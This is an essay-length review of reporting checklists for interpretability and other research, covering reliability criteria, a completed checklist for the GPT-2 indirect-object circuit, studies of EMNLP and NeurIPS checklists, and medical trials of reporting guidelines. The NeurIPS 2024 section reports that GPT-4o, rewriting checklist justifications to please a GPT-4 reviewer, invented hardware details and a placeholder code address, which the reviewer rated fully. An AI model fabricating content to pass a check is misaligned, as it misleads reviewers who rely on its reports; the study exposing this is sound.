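An author could meet all five of Lin and Liu's requirements and still report a score that changes with the choice of prompts. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1 — Reliability*, part of a website of standards for claims that a component carries out a particular computation, requires authors to recompute the score on at least 100 random subsamples of their prompts and report the range that contains 95% of the results. The suggested maximum width of this range is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Authors must also compare at least three splits of the prompts and repeat any step that involves randomness with at least three seeds (starting values for the random number generator). A result with no estimate of variation fails.

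Mechanistic Validity works through an example using the John-and-Mary circuit, whose published faithfulness is 87%. Suppose that scores from samples of 100 prompts had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. The interval would run from about 75% to 99%. With 400 prompts, the standard deviation would halve and the interval would run from 81% to 93%. That is still more than twice the suggested width of 5 points, which would take about 2,200 prompts to reach. Producing that many prompts is easy when a program fills names into templates, but laborious when people have to write each one. A larger sample from the same templates would also not show how faithful the circuit is on prompts worded differently.

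Even this criterion needs to be more precise, because it specifies subsamples of 80% of the prompts but not whether a prompt can appear twice in the same subsample. If repeats aren't allowed, the interval for a simple average is less than half as wide as it would be if they were. Two careful teams could therefore report widths of 4 and 9 points for the same data, and only one would meet the criterion.

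The site describes missing baselines as the most frequent source of false findings. For distributed alignment search and similar methods, it calls for reporting the score alongside the scores for random directions and for an untrained copy of the model. In an invented example, a score of 0.48 looks competitive with published work, but random directions score 0.38 and the untrained model scores 0.33, so the gains over these baselines are 0.10 and 0.15. The site gives no overall grade because, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, a single number would hide the difference between a circuit with strong evidence from one model and a circuit with moderate evidence from two.

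Bugaud's more demanding standard, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, would require researchers to register a falsifiable prediction before generating the test data, intervene on the network with proper controls, and then check that the claim holds outside the original conditions. This is a standard for conducting research, and a disclosure form could only record whether researchers had met it.

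### Guidelines that keep changing

Lan and colleagues want the field to write its guidelines on a shared, wiki-like platform, and they don't offer a finished list themselves. Anyone could propose an item, attach evidence for it and argue against other people's items. Someone who wanted to require a particular test would cite studies in which it had proved important, and critics could post contrary results too small to publish as papers.

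In their ten-step draft for auditing activation patching, auditors collect the model version, code, prompts and seeds, check that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the model's behaviour, reproduce some of the results, and repeat them with other metrics and prompts. In an imagined case, a hospital wants to rely on a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes every check until the auditors replace the probability of the label "urgent" with the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent". Several components that had looked important then have little effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the study's causal conclusion. A checklist could have recorded the metric, but the auditors had to rerun the analysis to learn that the choice mattered.

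Lan and colleagues also built a small tool that uses a language model to compare a written explanation with ten guidelines, marking a guideline as failed if the evidence for it is missing or unclear. A toy explanation of the John-and-Mary circuit passed eight. It failed the other two because it didn't report repeating the analysis with different random initialisations or checking how ties affected the result. The missing check on ties is the same problem that Sheng and Fu found. The tool is cheap to run, but it checks only the written explanation, so a confident false statement would pass.

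They want guidelines to be minimal and to serve as "Guides, not Doctrines", partly to avoid a false sense of rigour. They add that people should test and refine an audit system in practice before adopting or trusting it. A conference that imposed a new checklist on every author without a trial would be ignoring this advice.

### A completed checklist for the John-and-Mary circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentence, a task called indirect object identification. They argued that some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer the name movers away from "John".

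The checklist below combines items from the proposals above. The substantive answers come from the study's own results, and the empty answers are invented.

| Item | Substantive answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the claim, and how far does it extend? | Causal: 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small do most of the task, on sentences from 15 templates. The study did not investigate the multi-layer perceptrons in detail. | "We identify the mechanism for this task." |
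| 2. What are the scores of the circuit, the full model and a simpler circuit? | The full model's logit difference is 3.56. The circuit comes within 0.46 of it (87% faithfulness). A simpler circuit comes within 0.1. | "The circuit is highly faithful." |
| 3. Where did the replacement values for ablation come from? | Averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. Averages over the task's own sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. | "We followed standard practice." |
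| 4. Does the metric capture the behaviour? | It captures the choice between two names. The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time but gives it an average probability of only 49%. | "Logit difference is a common metric." |
| 5. Does the circuit include every pathway? | No. After a search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. | "We assume that the circuit is complete." |
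| 6. Does ablation activate dormant pathways? | Yes. Removing all the name movers cut the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The circuit includes eight of these. | "We assume that it does not." |
| 7. How much does the main score vary? | Not measured. The 87% is a single figure with no interval. | "The results are robust." |
| 8. What follows if the circuit is incomplete? | These heads are enough for most of the task under this ablation, but they are not all that the model uses. | "Readers should interpret the results with care." |

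Every box in the right-hand column contains an answer, so a check only for blanks would pass it. The uninformative answers to items 5 and 6 are the most troubling, because they look like the disclosures Lin and Liu want. An author who writes "we assume" about something the experiments have already disproved has followed the format but misled the reader. The form should therefore require authors to report the result of any test alongside each assumption, with "not tested" as a permitted answer.

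Item 2 would have been the most useful to a casual reader. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, matched the model more closely than the circuit that scored 87%, so the score alone is weak evidence for this particular set of heads. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it did better when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search. The paper reports all of this several pages after the abstract.

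Lin and Liu use the same study to illustrate their protocol, but they misdescribe it. They write that the researchers patched 10 heads and never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. The circuit has 26 heads, and the original paper has one section on the backup heads and another on testing completeness. Two advocates of disclosure overlooked these passages, which is a good argument for collecting such facts in one place. But it also suggests that a hurried checker might make similar mistakes.

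A completed form wouldn't have settled how much the circuit explains. Lan and colleagues mention that a later re-test using a different method, causal scrubbing, recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the causal evidence as only "Causally suggestive" and identifies specificity and confounding as its weakest points. This circuit isn't unusual. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits and found that those hard-coded into a model behaved as they should, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

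### Items that two strangers would mark the same way

A stranger can check item 3 by looking for the replacement values in the paper. Item 8 is harder to check because it requires judging whether the stated consequence follows. Joshi and colleagues have data on this difference. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had seven language models place the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder, using the same instructions and worked examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two coders, and set a target above 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 for the method but only 0.56 for the wording. All seven models gave the same answer for 70% of the methods and 34% of the wordings.

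In the main coding, done by Claude Opus 4.5 with human oversight, 53.5% of claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. The figure was 47% after excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Across the seven models, it ranged from 34% to 66%. If a conference used one of these models as its checker, the choice of model could nearly double an author's chance of being told to revise.

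Some of the disagreement may come from words that researchers use in several senses. The paper's coding instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the highest rung, but its checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who follows the checklist could write "encodes" based on a probe, and a checker who follows the coding instructions would then mark the claim as two rungs too high.

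Two independent checkers are more likely to agree on an item if it specifies one thing to report, where to report it, and how to treat a partial answer. "Discuss your identification assumptions" specifies none of these. "List each assumption, and give the page and result of any test, or write 'not tested'" is better, because checkers could agree on whether each entry is there and whether the cited page reports a test. They might still disagree about whether the test was any good, which is a question for expert reviewers. Agreement shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing items, though, since everyone can agree on whether a paper has a heading called "Assumptions", and authors can add one in seconds.

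Low agreement between checkers does limited harm when a guideline is voluntary, because authors can ignore an unclear item. Under a mandate, the same paper could pass with one checker and fail with another. Authors who noticed this would have reason to copy whatever wording had passed before. It would also be hard to tell whether the mandate was working. In the 30-paper audit, changing only the coding rule moved the share of papers with a substituted validation score from 63% to 87%, a difference large enough to hide a real improvement of 20 percentage points.

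Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement between coders (kappa) strengthens their case, because coders disagree when papers scatter their assumptions through the text, and a numbered section would fix this. Such a section could plausibly fix disagreement about whether a paper discloses anything, but their audits can't confirm it because none of the papers had one. A small trial could test it by having a few authors add the section and independent coders code the papers before and after.

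### Whether standards are premature

Critics of these proposals say that interpretability is too young for standards. The field hasn't settled what "faithfulness" means, and controls that seem adequate one year can prove too weak the next, as happened with the matched random direction in *What Would Falsify It?* A rule written too early could force everyone to run an inferior test and leave less time to find a better one. Barez and colleagues, who propose a framework with five dimensions, including stability and causal validity, share part of this worry. They caution that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and that applying all of it could take too many resources for large studies.

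Lin and Liu reply that their protocol doesn't impose a causal framework or statistical method, and that authors need only state what their own interventions already require. Lan and colleagues add that broad techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last even as their details change, and that waiting could leave a literature too large and varied to organise.

The reply works well for choices that authors know they made, such as the replacement values in an ablation, but less well for assumptions, since Makelov and colleagues described the misleading directions only a year after the circuit was published. Authors can now follow a template and state that their patch activates no dormant pathway, but a template that lists each method's assumptions is itself a standard, and it will be incomplete in ways that nobody can yet specify.

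The objection is therefore strongest against numerical thresholds and compulsory controls, and weak against a short list of facts about the experiment. Assumptions fall in between. Requiring authors to list the ones they know of seems reasonable if the list has a version number and a date for revision, and if checkers don't treat a complete list as proof that the claim is sound.

Lin and Liu also exempt papers that make no causal claim, so authors who dislike the requirement can avoid it by describing their findings as associations. That description would often be more accurate for a probing study, but in a circuit study authors could use it to get around the rule by writing "associated with" in the abstract and then describing what each head does in the rest of the paper.

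## How authors fill in mandatory checklists

No major conference yet requires a section on identification assumptions, so the best guide to how authors would complete one is how they fill in the checklists they already have to submit. EMNLP, a leading natural language processing (NLP) conference, published the checklists for every paper it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 3,214. Of these, 1,809 came from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for accepted papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive testing.

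### The forms from EMNLP 2025

The form covers limitations and risks, research materials such as code and datasets, experiments, human participants, and the use of AI assistants. It has 18 detailed questions, and most parts open with a general one, such as "Did you run computational experiments?" Authors answer Yes, No or N/A (not applicable). For detailed questions, they must cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer Yes, and give a reason or the missing information if they answer No, but they don't have to explain an N/A.

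Jinnath and Zhao used software and a language model to transcribe the forms, and found only three errors when they checked 2,911 items by hand. In the main track, 57.8% of answers were Yes, 11.3% were No and 30.9% were N/A. Authors answered Yes most often about limitations, materials and experiments, and least often about risks and human participants. Jinnath and Zhao conclude that authors take reproducibility more seriously than ethics, but part of the gap exists because many NLP papers involve no human participants, which makes N/A the right answer.

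That explanation doesn't cover the question about risks, which is compulsory for every paper. According to the study, 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. But it lists only 223 No answers in the main track, about 12% of papers, so the remaining 41% or so seem to have chosen N/A. Some of them may have thought about risks and found none, while others may have picked the one answer that needed no explanation.

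The study then graded 2,074 explanations for No answers by their length. Authors left 213 of them blank and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721, so about 45% failed. Length is a crude test, since the study's appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, and at eight words it would fail. The blanks are harder to excuse, and they were more common for risks (17%) than for AI assistants (3%). The 934 failures make up only about 3% of the main track's answers to detailed questions, so the accuracy of the Yes answers matters far more.

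Jinnath and Zhao looked at the sections that authors cited. They divided the number of references on each form by the number of different sections cited. The median score was 2.25, equivalent to 18 references to eight sections. They labelled 132 forms with a score above 4 as problematic, including one with more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. They object that these forms cite too many sections per question, so a reviewer may have to read several sections to verify one answer. But a high score may only mean that a paper has one long section on experiments. More worryingly, some authors answered the question about risks by citing a "Limitations" section that discussed only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao matched the references to the papers' text but did not have time to check whether the text answered the questions, so nobody knows how many of the Yes answers are true.

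In 281 main-track forms (15.5%) and 18.1% of Findings forms, authors contradicted themselves by answering No to a general question and then Yes to a question that depends on it. For example, some said that they used no research materials and then that they had documented them. Anyone can spot such a contradiction without opening the paper, so it is good evidence of inattention. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the dependent questions after a No, which would remove the contradictions but wouldn't make authors more attentive.

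They conclude that the checklist neither encourages good practice nor indicates a paper's quality. The data support the second claim fairly well, since Yes rates in the two tracks differed by only about two percentage points even on the questions where they diverged most. The first claim goes beyond the data, because a finished form can't show what authors would have done without it. The study does establish that about one author team in six submitted a form that contradicted itself, apparently knowing that the conference would publish it.

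### Earlier forms and claims about code

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous checklist forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and recommended publishing such forms to make authors more careful. Each form listed 17 or 18 details, such as the number of parameters in each model. Authors had to say whether their paper included each detail, but they did not have to include it.

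Of all the answers, 62.7% were Yes. Magnusson and colleagues compared the forms for accepted papers with an earlier hand count of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist existed, and found higher rates for eight of ten items. The increases may reflect better reporting, but they may also reflect overclaiming, because the later figures come from authors' own answers and the earlier ones from people who checked the papers. Once the checklist was in use, the rates barely changed from one conference to the next.

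Some authors clearly filled in the form without considering each item. They answered Yes to every item in 664 submissions, while only one submission answered No to every item. Submissions with more Yes answers generally had a higher acceptance rate, but the rate for all-Yes submissions was 3 to 10 percentage points below average at every conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these forms did not match the papers. At the one conference that allowed blanks, 89 submissions left every item blank, and their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below average.

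The clearest measure of false answers comes from another conference, NeurIPS 2019, where authors said that code was available for 38.8% of submissions. When at least one reviewer checked, the figure fell to 27.7%, so about 71% of the claims held up. Some of the rest may have been honest, since comments on the NLP forms show that some authors answered Yes because they planned to release their code later.

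The 71% figure is probably too high to use as the value of *a*, the share of flawed claims on which authors answer accurately, because it also covers authors whose work is sound and who can truthfully give the favorable answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 author teams ran a necessary control and say so. Of the 20 that didn't, 10 admit it and 10 answer Yes anyway. Then 80 of the 90 Yes answers are true, or 89%, but *a* is only 0.5.

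### A language model as assistant at NeurIPS 2024

If carelessness is the main problem, prompting authors to check their answers before submission might fix it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested this at NeurIPS, whose form by then had 15 questions and required a written justification for each answer. The study's tool gave GPT-4 the paper with each answer and justification, and asked it to point out discrepancies and suggest improvements. Only the authors saw the results.

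The participants were volunteers who responded to a blog post shortly before the deadline. The researchers received 539 responses to a survey at registration, 234 submissions covering 184 different papers, and 78 responses to a survey afterwards. People who volunteer for extra checking are probably more conscientious than the average author and more favourable to language models.

The assistant criticised 8 to 13 of the 15 answers on every form. About 70% of the 63 people who completed both surveys called it useful, and about 70% said they would revise their submission. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracies and 14 were about excessive strictness. In one case the assistant treated a study as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

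Most of the changes authors described were to the form. Of the 35 responses that named a specific change, 14 mentioned better justifications, six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing, and two mentioned correcting a wrong answer. In 40 cases, authors ran the same paper through the assistant again. They had changed at least one justification in 39 cases and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from No to Yes, but the researchers compared only the forms, so it isn't clear whether these authors had added error bars to their papers.

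In a second experiment, Goldberg and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications to satisfy the assistant, with three attempts per paper and no changes to the paper itself. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o made up some of the new justifications, describing computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and giving a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, even though it had the paper's text and could have looked for the hardware.

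Newer models would probably catch more of these inventions, but they can also write more convincing ones. The result also counts against one of Jinnath and Zhao's recommendations, a minimum word count for justifications, because an author with a language model can meet any word count in seconds without adding facts to the paper.

### Forms compared with papers and code

Medical researchers have compared authors' checklists with what their papers report, a comparison that is missing for EMNLP. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) randomly chose 12 clinical trials from three journals that require the CONSORT form and publish it with the paper. Six needed a specialised version of the form, for example because researchers had randomised whole groups instead of individual patients. None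 of them used it, although the specialised versions had been available for years.

For the other six trials, the researchers checked six core items, including randomisation, blinding and excluded participants. Only one paper fully matched its form. In one mismatch, the authors claimed on the form to have reported how they concealed the sequence of treatments, but the paper said only that someone had picked a card blindly for each participant. A reader can't tell from this whether the assignment stayed hidden until treatment began. A sample of 12 is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that mismatches got through despite the journals' strict written policy.

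Authors do no better in animal research. In *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023), Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues examined 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen papers stated that they complied with the ARRIVE guidelines, but none came close to full compliance. Only three included a checklist, and the answers did not match the papers. Some authors, for example, marked the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant".

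Kousholt and colleagues infer from three forms that submitting a checklist won't produce full compliance. Three is too few to support that, and the randomised trial of the ARRIVE form at *PLOS ONE* is a much better test. Kousholt and colleagues' finding about the 18 papers is more secure, but it mostly concerns authors who had written a sentence claiming compliance, which takes even less thought than going through a form item by item.

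In computational research, a checker can also run the code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, did this for 36 accepted papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each table and figure, authors stated which command reproduced it, what output to expect and how long the run would take. An AI agent then tested the code, and human reviewers approved 20 complaints about ten of the papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single submission. One team admitted that several scripts it had listed on its form as available were missing, then supplied them and corrected the form.

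Specific answers like these are more useful than a bare Yes because they are easy to prove wrong, but they can also mislead the checker. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers, using both completed and blank forms. The agent asked for corrections in 58% of checks with completed forms and 72% with blank ones. The lower rate was often reasonable because the authors had explained a limitation, such as restricted data. For one paper, however, all three runs with the completed form followed its instructions to build a table from saved results. With a blank form, one run went back to the code that generated the data and found a threshold different from the one in the paper.

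An interpretability checklist could have the same effect. If authors name the script that computes a circuit's faithfulness, a hurried checker may run it, get the published value and never look at how the authors chose the prompts.

### Why answers go wrong

Some authors misunderstand the questions or the answer options. Blanco and colleagues describe a trial report in which a nurse "randomly opened" a prepared envelope, which uses "random" in its everyday sense and doesn't explain how the researchers generated the sequence. On the NLP forms, some authors wrote No when they meant N/A. Similar confusion could arise in interpretability, where researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. An author could sincerely report a score that means something else to the reader.

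In other cases the problem is the item's wording. The CONSORT item on blinding begins "If done", so authors who blinded nobody may think they have nothing to report. Blanco and colleagues recommend deleting those two words. Rules on disclosing AI use are also unclear. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) points out that authors can't easily tell whether they need to disclose using AI to find literature or rephrase a paragraph. Some may not know that their word processor or search engine includes AI.

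Haste is easier to see, for example in the contradictions on the EMNLP forms. Authors are supposed to delete the block of instructions in the NeurIPS template before submitting, but the posted version of *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) still contains it, including the line that says to delete it. This is trivial in itself, but an author who overlooks that line may not have read the guidance on each question closely either. Kousholt and colleagues likewise suspect that authors spent very little time on the animal-research forms or knew little about animal welfare.

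Strategic answers are the hardest to identify because a deliberate false Yes looks the same as a careless one. The best evidence comes from a question many authors would rather not answer, which is whether they used AI to prepare their manuscript. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose such use, but fewer than 25% did so, according to a *Nature* report summarised by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

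That figure depends on a detection tool, but the tool appears to be accurate. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, report that it flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024 and 0.2% of those from before ChatGPT's release. They also found that journals rejected manuscripts containing AI-generated text more often before peer review, which would give authors a reason to hide it. But the tool can't distinguish writing from translation or editing, so some authors who didn't disclose AI use may have thought that help with their English didn't count.

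Published papers show a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* reports a study of more than 75,000 papers. Of the papers that showed statistical signs of AI use, about one in 40 disclosed it. Authors made these disclosures in the paper itself rather than on a form, and a direct question is harder to ignore than a general policy.

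*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a self-reported checklist verifies "intention, not execution", since someone who fabricated results could complete it as easily as anyone else. That is true, but few of the failed interpretability claims involved fabrication. A checklist can still reveal omitted details and missing controls if authors have no strong reason to hide them.

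### Why "yes" is the cheap answer

NeurIPS gives authors a reason to avoid answering No on its checklist. Its guidance warns that a No or N/A on whether the abstract's claims match the paper "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". It gives the same warning about a No on whether the paper includes enough information to reproduce its experiments. The completed checklist attached to *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) still includes the warning about claims. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reproduces instructions which add that reviewers can see the answers and will use them as one factor in their evaluation.

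The guidance on limitations is more reassuring. It acknowledges that authors may fear rejection if they are completely honest, and says reviewers will be told not to penalise honesty about limitations. An author who skipped a control should therefore be able to describe the gap as a limitation without penalty, but may still be penalised for answering No to a question elsewhere on the form.

Such an author can run the control, answer No or answer Yes. Running it takes time and computing power, which may be impossible to find on the day of the deadline. If the author considers only the chance of acceptance, a false Yes is the better bet when

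$$p \times L < q$$

Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers the false answer, *L* is how much the discovery would reduce the chance of acceptance, and *q* is how much an honest No would reduce it. Suppose an author expects a No to lower the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points and a discovered lie to lower it by 20. Lying then gives the paper a better chance of acceptance if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the author expects a No to lower the chance of acceptance by only 2 points, the threshold falls to 10%. Many authors would not lie however much it helped them, but the inequality also applies to milder choices, such as calling a weak control adequate.

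The evidence that reviewers penalise a No is weak. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, submissions with a Yes on a given item had an acceptance rate 0.9 points above average, and those with a No were 0.7 points below it. This gap of 1.6 points is small relative to the overall acceptance rate of 39.4%, and it may arise because weaker papers report less. Reviewers rated submissions with code as more reproducible, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but accepted them at nearly the same rate as those without. At NeurIPS 2019, a Yes on all but one of the items about experiments was associated with a below-average acceptance rate.

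Authors fill in the form before they see any reviews, so their answers depend more on what they expect reviewers to do than on what reviewers actually do. If they take the NeurIPS warning at face value, they may expect a No to hurt their paper several times more than it does. None of these studies measured that expectation. A conference could do so by removing the warning from a random half of its forms and comparing a sample of answers from each half with the papers. If honest No answers were more common without the warning, removing it would make the forms more accurate without requiring the conference to check more papers.

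## What randomised trials show about requiring and checking checklists

Careless answers would matter less if completing a checklist still led authors to report their research more completely. Medical journals have tested this by randomly assigning some manuscripts to a new checklist policy and the rest to the usual process. Such trials are rare. Blanco, Altman and colleagues (2019), in *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, found 31 ways of getting authors to follow guidelines, from lessons for graduate students to comments on papers after publication. Researchers had evaluated only 11 of these, four of them in randomised trials. More trials have appeared since. They all measure how well papers report research, not whether the research itself improved.

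### Journals that endorse a guideline

Most of the older evidence comes from comparing journals that endorse a guideline with journals that don't. CONSORT's encouraging record comes from a review of such comparisons, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012). Endorsing journals did better by a statistically significant margin on only five of the 27 measures. The largest difference was in reporting allocation concealment, which means hiding the next treatment assignment from whoever enrols patients. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. For example, if 30% of papers in other journals did so, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would.

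This evidence is limited, even though the review covers 16,604 trials. That total spans several kinds of comparison, and the result for allocation concealment comes from 2,396 trials. None of the reviewed studies randomly assigned journals to a policy. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT whether it had printed a supportive editorial or required a completed form, and they couldn't find out which journals checked the forms. A few journals with strict checks could therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of endorsement.

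There is even less evidence for other guidelines. *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement* (Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) looked at nine of them and found too few studies to tell whether endorsement helps. The scoping review overstates this result by describing it as showing "no improvements".

### A required form that nobody checked

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of a required form. Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to *PLOS ONE* to two groups. For 845 manuscripts, the journal emailed the authors that they had to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page where each item appeared before the manuscript could go further. The other 844 went through the usual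 process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the control group. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the total as 762. Two trained assessors scored each accepted manuscript without knowing its group, and a third settled their disagreements. ARRIVE was divided into 38 subitems for scoring.

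No manuscript in either group complied fully. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem in 38. The only subitem with a statistically significant improvement covers husbandry, such as the animals' food, lighting and temperature. The share of manuscripts reporting it rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Any laboratory can look up these facts after the experiment is over. The checklist did not increase the share of manuscripts reporting all of the Landis 4, the core items that matter most for judging an animal study (randomisation, blinding, sample-size calculation and exclusions). That share was 1.5% in the control group and 0.9% in the checklist group.

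The form probably had a small effect beyond husbandry. Reporting was better in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 subitems and worse on six, with an average gain of about 2.5 percentage points. The share of manuscripts that reported whether researchers had randomised the animals rose from 29.1% to 41.5%. A simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about 5 to 20 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although Hair and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. The main analysis didn't show this gain because ARRIVE puts randomisation and blinding in the same subitem, and reporting of blinding hardly changed. An interpretability checklist could hide progress in the same way if one item covered both the ablation method and the result of a null control.

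In nearly 60% of manuscripts, the researchers didn't state whether they had randomised, even with the form. Stating that they hadn't would have been enough, and most had submitted a form that specifically covered randomisation.

The trial tested a weak mandate. The journal asked twice for the form and then let the manuscript proceed without it, and 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts never had one. Excluding these made little difference to the results. The more important weakness is that nobody compared the completed forms with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues conclude that making a checklist "mandatory" without compliance checks has little or no impact. That is fair for the policy they tested, but they designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single subitem, and it could easily have missed smaller ones.

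The request also slowed the journal down. Manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of 9 days in the editorial office instead of 6, and took 13 days instead of 9 to reach an academic editor.

### Reminders to peer reviewers

A journal that can't check forms itself might ask its peer reviewers to do it. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two trials. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an extra email that listed ten important, often neglected reporting items and briefly explained each. They were asked to check the manuscript for these items and request any that were missing.

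The first trial covered reports of clinical trials at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*. The researchers randomised 510 manuscripts and analysed the 243 that the journals published. Papers whose reviewers got the email reported 69.3% of the ten items adequately, against 66.6% for the rest, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0). The second trial covered protocols, the plans that researchers write before a clinical trial starts, at *BMJ Open*. Among 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). Both results are compatible with no benefit or a small one, but they make a large benefit unlikely. The protocols had plenty of room to improve, since on average they reported fewer than half the items adequately.

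Speich and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that peer reviewers are unpaid and busy, and often know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. The second is that some reviewers may have missed the email, which came separately from the journal's normal instructions. The trials can't show whether reviewers ignored the request or asked for the missing items and were ignored by authors.

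A trial by Jones and colleagues, which Speich and colleagues describe, gave reviewers more help by supplying the main outcome that each study's researchers had registered beforehand, to compare with the one in the manuscript. This didn't make published papers agree with the registry any more often. Reviewers apparently need more than the right information to catch a discrepancy and get it corrected.

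*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Adding a statistician to the usual clinical reviewers improved the manuscripts, but suggesting that reviewers use a checklist had no statistically significant effect.

### Help for authors while they write

Another approach is to help authors while they are still writing the paper. In a 2015 trial of COBWEB, a writing tool based on CONSORT, students wrote six sections of a trial report from a published protocol. The tool split CONSORT items into short points and gave examples of good reporting, and the students who used it wrote much fuller reports. But they worked in an organised writing session with the protocol in front of them, whereas a real author may have to track down a missing detail or admit that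 nobody recorded it.

Researchers tested a related tool, WebCONSORT, under more realistic conditions by offering it to authors who were revising manuscripts for 46 journals. They found no improvement. Blanco and colleagues mention in their scoping review that 39% of the manuscripts that editorial staff in this trial had classified as randomised trials were other types of study, a mistake that would prevent a journal from sending authors the right form.

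In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested an intervention at an earlier stage, with 130 lead authors who were starting to write up a health study. Half received a Word template with the relevant guideline's items built into its headings, and the other half received only advice on which guideline to use. The team planned to recruit 206 authors and expected to lose about 30%, but 72% of the 130 dropped out or sent in unusable manuscripts. Among the remaining 37 manuscripts, those written with the template fully reported 57% of items and the others 50%. The difference was 6.9 points (interval −4.6 to 18.4), so the template may have been useless or more helpful than anything else journals have tried.

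The trial's incentive, a free report from guideline experts on what a manuscript was missing, may have been more effective than its template. Every author who sent in a manuscript received one. In a later survey, all 18 respondents who had received the report before submitting to a journal said they had changed their manuscript, 12 a little and six a lot. These answers rely on the memory of people who had shown unusual commitment by finishing the study, and nobody compared the later versions with the earlier ones.

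### An expert who reads the manuscript

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of this kind of feedback at *BMJ Open*. The journal already required a completed CONSORT form for clinical trials, and the study included only manuscripts submitted with one, so it tested the effect of adding a check when both groups already had the form.

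The checker was a doctoral student who had spent two years studying how to improve adherence to guidelines. For each of 12 manuscripts, the student used the authors' form to find the passages that covered eight core items, judged whether they were adequate, and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing. For example, the student would ask authors who had only called their trial "double-blind" to say who was blinded, and would include a published example of a good answer. The journal's editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews. Another 12 manuscripts received only the ordinary reviews.

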